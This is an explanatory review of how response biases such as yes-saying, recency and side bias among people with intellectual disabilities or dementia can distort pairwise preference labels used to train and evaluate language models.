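# Response biases in pairwise preference labels from people with cognitive impairments

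## Pairwise preference labels, the people who give them, and the Bradley-Terry model

A pairwise preference label records which of two options a person chose. The person is the respondent (usually called an "annotator" or "labeller" in machine-learning papers), and the options are often two outputs of an AI system. Developers use the labels to train language models and to find out which of two models does better. Both uses assume that the choice depends at least partly on the content of the options. Some people with intellectual disabilities or other cognitive impairments tend to answer "yes", or to choose the last or the right-hand option, whatever the content. These tendencies are called response biases.

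In a typical case, an adult with an intellectual disability sees two short German texts side by side on a tablet. A language model wrote both as simpler versions of one news sentence about an Austrian politician who used to be the treasurer of an association and will now look after his party's finances. The left-hand text gives each job its own sentence. The right-hand text is a single sentence that omits the old job and wrongly calls the politician a *former* member of parliament. Under each text is a button labelled "I understand this text better", and the respondent taps one. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) collected labels this way from adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*. They left the original sentence off the screen to reduce the reading load, so a label records only which text the respondent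 found easier to understand, and respondents could not notice the error about parliament.

Developers can train a model on a few thousand such taps so that it writes more texts of the kind people tapped. They can also use the taps to test a new model against the old one, by showing people a text from each and counting how often they tap the new model's.

Experts can give the labels instead, and Gao and colleagues point out that they often supply the training data for simplification systems. People with intellectual disabilities are usually consulted only at the final evaluation, if at all, when their answers no longer change the system. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) describes training without human labels, using the preferences of a language model that acts as judge, which is cheap and easy to scale. But the model's preferences are still a guess about what a reader with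 an intellectual disability finds easy.

People without cognitive impairments can be poor substitutes for people with them when judging how hard a text is. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) gave the same German texts to 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 adults without cognitive impairments. Each text came in its original version, a version simplified by a professional and a version simplified by a machine. The readers without impairments rated the machine's versions about as hard as the originals, while the readers with intellectual disabilities rated them slightly easier. A developer who had asked only the readers without impairments would have concluded that the machine's simplification didn't help. Those readers also all answered 25 of the 48 comprehension questions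 correctly, so their answers to those questions could not be used to tell which version was harder.

Another reason to ask people with intellectual disabilities directly is the principle that they should be able to speak for themselves. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial that used questionnaires adapted for them, treats asking them directly as essential for this.

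### Intellectual disability and other cognitive impairments

*Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, defines intellectual disability as significant limitations in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour that begin before the age of 22. Intellectual functioning means learning, reasoning and problem solving, and an IQ of around 70, or as high as 75, generally indicates a significant limitation. Adaptive behaviour means everyday skills such as reading, handling money, following rules, looking after oneself and using a telephone. The American Psychiatric Association estimates that about 1% of people have an intellectual disability, and that about 85% of these cases are mild.

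The degrees of intellectual disability are mild, moderate, severe and profound. *The reclassification of neurodevelopmental disorders in ICD-11* (Tebartz van Elst, Riedel and Biscaldi-Schäfer, 2025) gives approximate IQ bands of 55 to 69 for mild, 40 to 54 for moderate and below 40 for severe under the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases. The previous edition, the ICD-10, put profound at an estimated IQ below 20.

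For anyone collecting labels on text, language matters more than the IQ band. The ICD-11 entry in Find-A-Code's *6A00.0 Disorder of intellectual development, mild* mentions difficulty with complex language and academic skills. CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, moderate* says that language at the moderate degree varies from person to person but is generally basic. *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* explains that, under both the ICD-11 and the American diagnostic manual, assessment of severity should now focus on adaptive behaviour more than IQ. So a description of respondents as having "moderate intellectual disability" is a poor guide to whether a particular person can read and compare two sentences.

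"Cognitive impairment" is a wider and looser term. Some clinicians use it only for a decline from a person's earlier level, which excludes lifelong intellectual disability; Fondation Alzheimer's *Cognitive impairment* quotes this definition. The broad sense is more useful for preference labels, because a limitation in memory, attention or language can affect a comparison whatever its cause. It includes dementia, which affects memory, thinking and daily activities and gets worse over time. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) puts the number of people living with dementia in 2021 at 57 million. The broad sense also includes acquired brain injury, which can follow a concussion or a stroke and can happen at any stage of life, according to the *Glossary* of W3C, the body that writes web standards.

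Most of the research on response biases concerns intellectual disability. Someone with dementia who has forgotten the first text by the end of the second may well favour the second, but this is a guess based on how forgetting might affect the comparison. With dementia, a person's answers may also be a poor guide to the answers they would give a few months later.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on taps, a developer needs a rule that connects choices with quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every option has a score $s$, and the probability that a respondent prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

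$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so respondents should choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The score gap equals the log-odds of the preference. For example, 73% corresponds to odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. This makes it easy to add other influences on the same scale, such as a pull towards whichever option came first.

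In practice the scores are unknown, and fitting the model means estimating them from people's choices. If respondents choose A over B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. Only the gaps have meaning, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The gaps must also add up. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, which means respondents should choose A over C in about 88% of comparisons. This is an assumption about how people choose, and their actual choices can violate it.

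The model in this form also doesn't allow for an answer of "no difference", which readers do give when they can. When readers compared summaries with simplified versions in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), 42 judgments of how natural the texts sounded were "no difference". If a respondent has to press one of two buttons and the texts are about equally easy, even a weak habit can decide which one they press.

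A reward model is a neural network that takes a source text and a candidate output and returns a score, the reward. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry formula gives a high probability to the choices that respondents made. A language model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write outputs with a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, and an output's score is a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the trained model to its probability in the frozen copy. The same function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability of the recorded choice, which training increases for each pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Gao and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the preferred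 text and halving that of the other gives a score difference of $0.1 \times \ln 4$, about 0.14, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 53%.

Either method needs only the source text, the winner and the loser. These don't show which text the respondent saw first, so no one can tell from them whether a tap came from habit or understanding. To make that possible to check, the label also has to include the order in which the respondent saw the texts.

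### Random error, response bias and real preference

Suppose a respondent sees one pair of texts ten times over several weeks, five times with text A on the left and five times with A on the right. An expert thinks A is easier.

If the respondent is tired and taps without reading, the error is random. Text A gets about five of the ten taps, and so does each side of the screen. Säuberli and colleagues found that some of their readers with intellectual disabilities got through texts at up to thousands of words per minute, which means that they skimmed or skipped them. The researchers suspect that ratings become more random once a reader stops reading.

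A respondent who taps the right-hand button every time shows a response bias. Text A again gets five taps, but the right side gets all ten.

If the respondent taps text B all ten times, wherever it appears, that is a preference, even if it looks odd to the expert. B might have shorter words and a grammar mistake that bothers only the expert. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that their readers without disabilities may have been more sensitive to language errors than the readers with intellectual disabilities.

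A developer who counts only which texts were chosen cannot tell the tired respondent from the one who always taps on the right, because both split five to five. Filtering respondents by their agreement with the expert is worse, because it would remove the only one who did the task. The respondent with a real preference never agrees with the expert, while the other two each agree about half the time.

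Real respondents' answers mix preference with error, and the two can be hard to separate afterwards. Säuberli and colleagues tried several measures with readers with intellectual disabilities, and difficulty ratings were the worst at distinguishing original texts from professionals' simplifications. They suggest two explanations, that these readers differ a lot in what they find hard and that some had stopped reading. The first is real preference and the second is random error, but the study does not show how much each contributed.

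### The response biases and the questions they need

*Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* (Kumar, Sawhney and colleagues, 2024), a review of questionnaires and rating scales, describes response biases as common among people with intellectual disabilities and names yes-saying, nay-saying and recency bias. Primacy bias is a term from general survey research, and *A randomized trial of mailed questionnaires versus telephone interviews* discusses it as a preference for the first answer categories. Side bias needs a separate name because the side an option appears on doesn't always determine whether it is read first or second.

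| Bias | What the respondent tends to do, regardless of content | Question format it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying (acquiescence) | Answers "yes" or agrees | Yes/no or agree/disagree |
| Nay-saying | Answers "no" or disagrees | Yes/no or agree/disagree |
| Recency bias | Chooses the option heard or read last | Two or more options, one after another |
| Primacy bias | Chooses the option heard or read first | Two or more options, one after another |
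| Side bias | Chooses the option at one place on the screen or table | Two or more options laid out in space |

Yes-saying can't affect the answer when people choose by tapping one of two texts, because "yes" isn't an option. It can when the comparison is worded as a question about one of the texts. Asked "Is the first text easier?", a yes-sayer says "yes" whichever text comes first, which looks the same in the data as primacy bias. A nay-sayer's answers to the same question look like recency bias.

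Recency bias and side bias are also easy to confuse. People read German from left to right, so on a side-by-side screen they normally read the right-hand text last, and a long run of right-hand taps could reflect either bias. Reading the right-hand text aloud first would distinguish them. The distinction matters because the two biases may have different causes. Recency bias could plausibly come from memory difficulties. Kumar and colleagues note that short-term memory difficulties can keep a person from holding a question in mind while deciding on an answer, and in the study by Säuberli and colleagues, readers with an intellectual disability could repeat a median of 4.5 digits in order, compared with 7 for the other readers. A habit of tapping on the right could instead come from the way the person holds the tablet.

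People without impairments show all of these biases too. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* describes yes-saying in ordinary surveys, where it may come from respondents who take shortcuts and pay only superficial attention. According to research summarised in *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, biased answers become more likely as a question demands more of a person, so the bias depends at least partly on the question. *Questioning the answer* reports the argument, associated with Rapley and Antaki, that yes-saying by people with intellectual disabilities may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who answers, although psychologists have treated it as a disposition of the people answering.

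## Yes-saying in people with intellectual disabilities

Researchers can't tell from a single "yes" whether a person agrees or is yes-saying, so they have to check it against other evidence, such as the answer to a second question that means the opposite, a known fact, or a report from someone who knows the person. All of these checks also pick up things that aren't yes-saying, which is partly why estimates of its frequency differ.

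### Measuring yes-saying

In a reversed pair, the interviewer asks "Is the first text easier?" and, some questions later, "Is the second text easier?" Anyone who says "yes" to both has contradicted themselves. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) point out in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* that if all the questions are worded in the same direction, a yes-sayer looks the same as someone who actually agrees with everything. They also warn against treating every double "yes" as yes-saying, because a respondent may have missed the reversal or misunderstood one of the questions.

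Their data show that people can give clashing answers to opposite statements without yes-saying. They used a postal questionnaire on tiredness from 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which included the statements "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot". The answers to this pair clashed badly for 31 patients, of whom only 9 had agreed with both statements and 22 had disagreed with both. Some of the 22 may have been right, since a person of moderate strength can honestly deny both.

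Guessing also produces double yeses. Suppose a respondent has lost the thread and says "yes" to each question with probability $q$, independently. A double "yes" then has probability $q^2$ and a double "no" has probability $(1-q)^2$. With $q = 0.5$ each comes to 25%, so in a group that answered by tossing coins, a quarter would look like yes-sayers. It is more informative to subtract one share from the other:

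$$q^2 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - 1$$

The result is 0 for people who answer at random and 1 for people who always say "yes". A researcher who counts only the double yeses can't tell habitual agreement from guessing.

Questions whose true answer is plainly "no", such as whether it is snowing on a hot day, avoid the problem of ambiguous opinions. But a respondent who says "yes" may have misheard, may be joking or, if the question is about a skill, may be showing off. These questions also tend to be easy. If people say "yes" mainly when they can't work out an answer, easy questions will make yes-saying look rarer than it is on the harder questions that researchers care about.

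Researchers can also put the same questions to an informant, usually a relative or a paid carer, and treat any extra favourable answers from the person as yes-saying. But according to research summarised in *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility* (Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues, 2024), carers can be reliable about facts but tend to underestimate a person's quality of life and often fail to recognise distress.

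A study by the same researchers shows that people can rate themselves higher than their carers do without leaning towards "yes". Eighteen adults, with mild intellectual disability or IQs a little above that range, and their carers rated the adults on 30 everyday skills from 0 to 3. The adults' ratings averaged 2.35 and the carers' averaged 1.70. At least three months later, the researchers repeated the exercise with simpler questions and a simpler answer scale. The averages were then 2.08 and 1.84, so the gap had shrunk from 0.65 to 0.24. The original scale had required people to combine whether they could do something, whether they needed help or reminders, and how often they did it when needed. Many answered only how often they did it, which made their scores too high.

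For preference labels an informant is of little use anyway, because a carer can't know which of two texts another person found easier.

### How common it is

The view that people with intellectual disabilities are prone to yes-saying comes mostly from Sigelman and colleagues' 1981 paper *When in Doubt Say Yes*. They interviewed children and adults who lived in institutions and children who lived in the community. They found a strong tendency to say "yes", especially at lower IQs, and concluded that answers to yes/no questions are generally suspect. Yet yes/no questions also let more people take part than most other formats do. In this line of research, people gave appropriate answers most often to yes/no questions and choices between pictures, less often to either/or questions, and least often to spoken multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

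In *Acquiescence in Quality-of-Life Interviews with Adults Who Have Mental Retardation*, Matikka and Vesala (1997) put four reversed pairs to 616 people. Between 11.1% and 36.3% acquiesced, depending on the pair. Yes-saying did not correlate significantly with level of disability.

The threefold spread must come largely from the questions, since it appeared within one group of respondents. Some wordings are harder than others, and some pairs are not true opposites. For example, a person can be happy with their home and still want to move, so they may sincerely answer yes to questions about both.

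The lack of a correlation between yes-saying and level of disability is harder to interpret. In a sample of 616, any correlation stronger than about 0.08 would normally be significant, so a strong link should have shown up. But four pairs are a crude measure of one person's yes-saying, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

Ramirez (2005) also did not find the pattern that Sigelman and colleagues had reported. In *Evaluating Acquiescence to Yes–No Questions in Fear Assessment*, 75 children with intellectual disabilities, aged 10 to 13, and 240 children without them, aged 6 to 13, answered a questionnaire about fears. Ten of its items, which followed design recommendations by Finlay and Lyons (2002), measured yes-saying. The two groups' yes-saying scores did not differ significantly. Among the children with intellectual disabilities, yes-saying did not correlate significantly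 with IQ (correlation of −0.16).

This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. With 75 children, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.07, so the data fit either no link or a moderate one in the direction Sigelman and colleagues found. The comparison group also included children as young as six. According to research cited in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias* (Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen, 2022), yes-saying can account for twice as much of the variation in children's answers as in adults'. If it is also stronger in six-year-olds than in twelve-year-olds, including the youngest children may have hidden a difference between the groups.

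Rates of yes-saying also depend on whom researchers leave out. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* analysed interviews with 11,391 adults who used disability services in the United States. Only 62.1% answered the questions and, in the interviewer's judgement, understood them and responded consistently. Researchers who include only these people will probably find less yes-saying than those who include everybody, because leaving out the others removes many of the inconsistent answers.

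A figure such as 11% or 36% therefore describes particular questions put to a particular group, and it doesn't carry over to a new labelling task. The three studies support the view that some people with intellectual disabilities say "yes" to some questions whatever the content, but they give much less support to the idea that a diagnosis or an IQ score can identify those people in advance. The figures are also old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure yes-saying in people with intellectual disabilities are hard to find, and the more recent work by Kooijmans and others is mostly about how to make questions easier and how helpers affect the answers.

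### Why people say "yes"

Psychologists who see yes-saying as a disposition usually attribute it to a wish to please or a habit of submitting. Many people with intellectual disabilities depend on others for housing, money and outings, and so have good reason not to contradict them.

The Dutch trial by Kooijmans and colleagues tested part of this explanation. The residents' council at a treatment centre for young people suspected that the centre's satisfaction scores were inflated, and suggested that the care workers who helped with the survey might be the reason. Most residents of such centres have a mild intellectual disability or an IQ between 70 and 84. The researchers randomly assigned 120 residents aged 11 to 23 to complete the survey alone, with a care worker, or with a research assistant they had never met. On a scale from 0 to 4, average satisfaction was 2.49 for those who completed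 it alone, 2.88 with a care worker and 2.45 with the research assistant.

Scores rose when a care worker helped but not when the research assistant did, which a general habit of submitting to adults wouldn't explain. The researchers then discussed the results with 17 young people from the same centres, who talked about not wanting to make a care worker angry or hurt the worker's feelings. Some also wanted to seem to be doing well, because that might get them home sooner. One 17-year-old said that "you sort of say what the care worker wants you to say".

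Every question in the trial was positively worded, so a higher score could come from yes-saying, which is agreeing regardless of content, or from deliberately flattering the home. No one knows which scores were true, either. Some of the young people thought that residents might give very low scores on purpose when they were alone.

Finlay and Lyons placed more emphasis on the questions. In *Acquiescence in Interviews with People Who Have Mental Retardation* (2002), they argued that people may say "yes" because a question is too complex in its grammar or in the judgement it requires. An earlier review, *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires*, lists judgements of quantity and generalisations among the sources of difficulty. To answer "Is the first text easier?", a respondent has to compare how easy two texts are, one of them from memory.

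A theory of how people understand statements may explain why someone confused by a question says "yes" rather than "no". *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* applies this theory to questionnaires. According to the theory, people automatically accept a statement as they take it in. Reconsidering and perhaps rejecting it is a second step that takes effort, so anyone who lacks the ability or motivation for that step answers "yes". Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recalls that psychologists first thought of acquiescence, or yes-saying, as a tendency to agree with items that people don't know how to answer.

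The skills questionnaire provides some evidence that difficult questions push people towards the favourable answer. Kooijmans and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers, and then judged whether each score matched the explanation. With the original wording, 24% of scores were too high and 5% were too low. With the simpler version, 8% were too high and 4% were too low. Nearly all of the improvement was in the scores that were too high. If difficulty had merely made people guess, both kinds of error should have fallen noticeably.

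The fit is loose, though, because misreading the answer scale also pushed scores up. The researchers simplified the scale and the wording together, so the two effects are mixed. The participants were also answering for the second time, and the researchers who judged the matches had done the interviews and knew which version each person had used. Confusion did not always lead to the favourable answer either. One participant who never hurt anyone answered "never" to a statement about refraining from saying or doing things that might hurt others, when the correct answer was "always". In a reversed pair, this kind of mistake would make a considerate person look like a nay-sayer.

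Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, attribute yes-saying to the way interviews are conducted. They analysed quality-of-life interviews turn by turn. When a reply doesn't fit one of the boxes on the form, the interviewer rephrases the question, suggests an answer, or asks again. In ordinary conversation, being asked again often means that the first answer was wrong, so it is reasonable that a person may change it. The interviewer then records a contradiction or an agreement that they helped to produce. Rapley and Antaki call such answers "pseudo-acquiescent". They also found respondents who resisted pressure to change their answers, which is hard to explain if people with intellectual disabilities are generally submissive.

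Care staff can shape answers in similar ways. In *Shaping clients' answers*, Antaki, Young and Finlay (2002) studied staff who interviewed people with intellectual disabilities about the services they received. The staff departed from the questionnaire's script, which the researchers argue may have prompted "better" answers. Close analysis of conversations can show how an interviewer produces a "yes", but not what share of all yeses come about this way. Nor do a few examples of people keeping to their own answers show that everyone does.

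The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce yes-saying:

| Explanation | Simpler questions | A stranger asks, not a carer | The interviewer accepts the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to please the person asking | Little change | Less yes-saying | Little change |
| Question too complex | Less yes-saying | Little change | Little change |
| The interviewer's follow-up questions | Some reduction, if fewer answers need a follow-up | Depends on how closely each keeps to the script | Less yes-saying |

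No experiment seems to have varied all of these conditions with the same respondents, used questions whose true answers are known, and recorded the interviews. Each existing study does part of this, and some of the results fit more than one explanation. The care workers in the Dutch trial had instructions to follow the survey manual. If they reworded questions or nodded at favourable answers anyway, as the staff in the study by Antaki and colleagues might have done, the higher scores came partly from how they interviewed and not only from the respondents' wish to please. Recordings of the sessions could have shown whether they did.

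The spread in Matikka and Vesala's results is evidence against general submissiveness as the only explanation, because a person who simply submits should agree with every pair at about the same rate. Difficult questions would explain the spread better, but it could also arise because some pairs were poor opposites or led interviewers to probe more. Several explanations could also be true at once, since the same person might say "yes" to one question because it was too hard and to another because a care worker was listening.

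When someone labels texts alone on a tablet, no interviewer is there to rephrase the question, so pseudo-acquiescent answers can't arise unless a helper steps in. A wish to please should also matter less, at least if the respondent believes that nobody they depend on will see the answers, but comparing two texts is still difficult.

### Cognitive ability in the general population, and dementia

If people say "yes" because questions are hard for them, yes-saying should also be more common at lower levels of cognitive ability among people without intellectual disabilities. Studies do find this, but the link is usually weak. Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns*, cite studies of personality questionnaires in which people with lower cognitive ability agreed more regardless of content. They describe the relationships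 between ability and answering patterns in general as consistent but modest. They add that a poor pattern of answers may also come from carelessness, distraction or tiredness.

Yes-saying also falls with education and income, and rises with age, in most regions of the world. *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* found this in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The pattern fits the idea that yes-saying comes from difficulty understanding questions, but people with little money or schooling may also feel less able to contradict an interviewer. Across countries, the best predictor of yes-saying was a high level of corruption, a link that is easier to explain by caution towards strangers who ask questions than by trouble understanding the questions. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent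 and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* cites earlier research that links yes-saying to low self-confidence, a lack of assertiveness and lower cognitive ability.

Results are stronger for other kinds of low-effort answering. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* measured memory, numerical ability and verbal ability directly in a general-population sample. People with lower scores were more likely to give the same answer to a whole list of questions, choose the middle option and answer "don't know", and these effects were large even after controlling for education. Nearly half of earlier studies had found no effect of ability on low-effort answering, which the researchers attributed to the use of poor proxies instead of a proper test. Their estimate may be somewhat too high, because people who take shortcuts in a survey may also take them in the ability test.

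None of this gives an estimate for people with intellectual disabilities, because they are a very small part of any general-population sample. A modest correlation across the general population could occur whether yes-saying rises steeply at the lowest levels of ability or doesn't rise there at all. The direct evidence at those levels still comes from Sigelman and colleagues, Matikka and Vesala, and Ramirez, whose results conflict.

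Published rates of yes-saying are even harder to find for dementia. The nearest evidence comes from the quality-of-life interviews in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia*. Participants often asked "Is that right?" after answering, or looked to the interviewer or their care partner for confirmation. People who look for approval this way may be easy to lead, but the researchers didn't measure how often anyone said "yes" regardless of content. They noticed that participants had less trouble with concrete questions that had clear answer options than with abstract ones about dignity or independence.

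Avoiding yes/no questions altogether could also exclude some people. *Principles and Strategies of Interviewing People with Advanced Dementia* found that closed questions, and even leading ones, could help participants express themselves, provided the interviewer immediately checked the answer with them. A respondent who can manage only "yes" or "no" may still prefer one of two texts, but a single "yes" is not enough to establish that preference.

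## Choosing the last or the right-hand option

An interviewer can stop people from saying "yes" to everything by asking an either-or question, such as "Is the first text easier, or the second?" The respondent then has to name one of the two. But some people choose whichever option the interviewer mentions last.

### Either-or questions put to adults with intellectual disabilities

Sigelman and colleagues compared yes/no with either-or questions in 1981. Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, also separated the effect of a question's format from the effect of its topic. Rubin interviewed 115 adults with intellectual disabilities in the American Midwest, using yes/no, either-or and multiple-choice questions. In each format, Rubin asked about three things that people usually like (their home, friends they had named, and friends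 in general) and three that they usually don't (prison, a particular physical pain, and pain in general). Few people are satisfied with prison, so someone who says they are is probably responding to the question's wording.

Half of the respondents showed what Rubin called an echolalia effect on the either-or and multiple-choice questions. Echolalia is repeating words one has just heard, and here it means answering with the option the interviewer mentioned last.

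That doesn't establish that half of them habitually chose the last option, because the share depends on how many such answers it takes to count. Suppose an interviewer asks three either-or questions, each in both orders, and counts anyone who chooses the last option both times on at least one question. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 1/4 chance of doing this on any one question and a $1 - (3/4)^3$, or 58%, chance of doing it on at least one of the three. About 58% of people who answered at random would therefore seem to have a recency bias.

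The same arithmetic applies to Rubin's yes/no questions. Only 15% of respondents answered three reversed pairs without contradicting themselves. Random answers would achieve this 12.5% of the time, since each pair has an even chance of producing a contradiction. The questions were hard for most respondents, but they were not necessarily guessing, because a mixture of careful respondents and people who always say yes could also produce the 15%.

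A comparison within the same group of people is more informative. When the options were "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied", Rubin found no recency effect at all. So whatever produces recency in these adults, it depends on the question and doesn't follow them from one question to the next. (The most accurate answers came from a scale of five drawn faces.)

Studies like this also miss the people who might be most affected. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 studies on making questionnaires usable for people with intellectual disabilities. These studies usually excluded anyone with a more than moderate disability, and many also required a certain level of speech or comprehension. As with yes-saying, leaving these people out may make recency look rarer than it is.

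### Experiments with young children

The best-controlled experiments on recency bias were done with young children. Two-year-olds are just starting to talk, whereas an adult with an intellectual disability may have been answering other people's questions for forty years, so the experiments can't show how common the bias is in adults. They can show how large it can get and what makes it stronger.

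Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019), in *Cake or broccoli?*, asked 24 toddlers, aged about two, to make choices for two bears, Rori and Quinn. A typical question was "Should Rori bring a lunchbox or a backpack to school?" The child answered and got a sticker of the chosen object. After 20 questions about one bear, the experimenter asked the same 20 about the other, with the order of the options reversed. When the toddlers answered aloud, they chose the second option 85.2% of the time. Individually, 22 of the 24 chose it significantly more often than chance.

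Asking in both orders makes it possible to work out how much of this was about the objects. A child who cares only about lunchboxes and backpacks will choose the second option in one order and the first in the other, which comes to 50%. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which children chose the second option both times, and $f$ the share on which they chose the first both times. The overall share of second choices is then

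$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - f}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.852 gives $c - f = 0.704$, so on at least about 70% of the questions, the children changed their answer when the order changed. Some of these changes could be sincere, since a child may want a red shirt for Rori and a yellow one for Quinn. But sincere changes should produce two first choices as often as two second choices, and so would cancel out in $c - f$.

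On the Bradley-Terry scale, 85.2% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.75, so the option mentioned first would need a score about 1.75 higher than the other's to be chosen half the time.

The toddlers' bias was about as strong when the options came in the middle of the question as when they came at the end. In the lunchbox question, for example, the options are followed by "to school". So the toddlers weren't simply echoing the end of the sentence; they had to pick out the word "or" and remember what came after it.

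The bias seems to fade early in everyday talk. Sumner and colleagues also took 534 either-or questions from transcripts of conversations between an adult and a child. The children answered 58% of them with one of the two options. Two-year-olds favoured the second option, and three- and four-year-olds chose the two about equally often. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody controlled the order of the options, and a parent who expects the child to want a banana may well put "banana" last.

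Preferences have no right answer, so it is hard to tell a bias from taste. Mehrani and Peterson (2015), in *Recency Tendency*, avoided this problem by asking about facts. They showed 90 Persian-speaking children in Iran, aged three to five, a short animation about animals in a jungle, and then asked 16 questions such as "Who was snoring, the rabbit or the chicken?" The right answer came first in half the questions and second in the other half, and the children did better when it came second. The researchers then reversed the order of the options in every question and got the same result with 67 other children, which rules out the possibility that the questions with the right answer second were simply easier.

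The tendency weakened with age, in a revealing way. When the right answer came second, three-year-olds did as well as older children. When it came first, they did significantly worse. Suppose a child knows the answer with probability $k$ and otherwise picks the second option with probability $p$:

$$P(\text{correct, answer second}) = k + (1-k)\,p$$

$$P(\text{correct, answer first}) = k + (1-k)(1-p)$$

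Suppose two children each choose the second option 90% of the time when they don't know the answer ($p = 0.9$). A child who knows half the answers will be right 95% of the time when the correct option comes second and 55% when it comes first. For a child who knows 80% of the answers, the figures are 98% and 82%. Mehrani and Peterson found this same pattern, so the older children in their study may have been just as inclined to choose the second option when they didn't know the answer, but have been in that position less often. The researchers didn't check how well the children remembered the story, so we can't tell from their data.

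The children rarely said they didn't know, although the researchers had told them they could. They said it on 9 of 1,440 questions in the first experiment and 13 of 1,072 in the second. A child who doesn't know the answer but won't say so has to choose on some other basis.

Not every study of children finds recency. Peterson and Grant (2001), in *Forced-choice*, asked preschoolers two-option questions. The first option was right in a third of the questions, the second in another third, and neither in the rest. Questions with no right option should be the most sensitive to position bias, because knowing the answer doesn't help a child choose. According to Mehrani and Peterson, the children chose both options equally often, yet the same children tended to say "yes" to yes/no questions. So yes-saying and recency don't have to occur together, and a respondent who passes a test for one may still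 have the other.

Mehrani and Peterson offer several possible reasons for the disagreement. The children in the 2001 study had taken part in the events they were asked about, which may have made them easier to remember than a cartoon. Forgetting seems to matter, because in another study they discuss, children who were asked about a visit to the dentist showed worse response biases six to eight weeks later than straight afterwards. Intonation might matter too. An English speaker's voice normally rises on the first option and falls on the second, which makes the first stand out, whereas in Persian it often rises on both. But two other studies in English did find recency, so intonation can't be the whole explanation. Mehrani and Peterson conclude that the reasons are still unclear.

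### The memory explanation

Sumner and colleagues think that recency comes from the limits of working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it. One part of it, the phonological loop, holds the sound of the last few words. On this account, the first option's sound enters the loop when the respondent hears it, and the second option's sound then replaces it unless the respondent silently repeats the first. A respondent who answers aloud has to say one of the options, so they say the one still in the loop.

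Such a respondent may have understood both options and even liked the first one better when they heard it, but their answer doesn't show which one they prefer.

If this is right, longer options should make recency stronger, because they take up more of the loop. Sumner and colleagues tested this by asking 24 other children, aged three and four, to help name toys. The experimenter offered two invented names, as in "Should we name this toy Stog or Meeb?", and later offered the same two in the opposite order. Both names in a pair had the same number of syllables, from one to four. Each extra syllable multiplied the odds of choosing the second name by about 1.6 (an increase of 0.47 in log-odds). At that rate, a child who chose the second of two one-syllable names half the time would choose the second of two four-syllable names about 80% of the time. Individual children differed widely, though.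 Fourteen significantly favoured the second name, and three or four favoured the first.

If poor memory explains recency, children with poorer memories should also show more of it. The same children took a memory test in which they repeated made-up words, but neither their scores nor their ages predicted how often they chose the second name. This doesn't support the explanation and may count against it, although a moderate link could easily go unnoticed with only 24 children. The researchers also suggest that giving the memory test straight after the naming game may have affected the scores.

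A rival explanation is that people choose the last option when they are in doubt. Mehrani and Peterson describe an experiment by Fritzley and colleagues in which recency was stronger when children were asked about unfamiliar objects or given questions that made no sense. Doubt could explain this, but so could memory, because unfamiliar things are harder to hold in mind. The toddlers' answers are weak evidence against doubt, since the questions they were asked included rare words such as "ganache" and "khaki", and word frequency did not significantly affect the bias.

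The bias toward the last option should also be weaker when the options are shown as pictures than when they are only spoken, because respondents don't have to remember the options and can point without needing the words. The toddlers' answers fit this prediction. If a child hadn't answered after hearing the question twice, the experimenter held up the two stickers and asked again. When the children then pointed, they chose the second option 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

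The children pointed only on questions that they had already failed to answer. Those questions, or the children's mood by then, may have differed from the rest, so this comparison doesn't establish that pictures eliminate recency bias. The experimenter also placed the stickers on the left and right at random, so a child who always pointed to the right would have chosen the second option about half the time too. The 51.6% is therefore evidence against recency bias in pointing, but it can't show whether the children favored one side.

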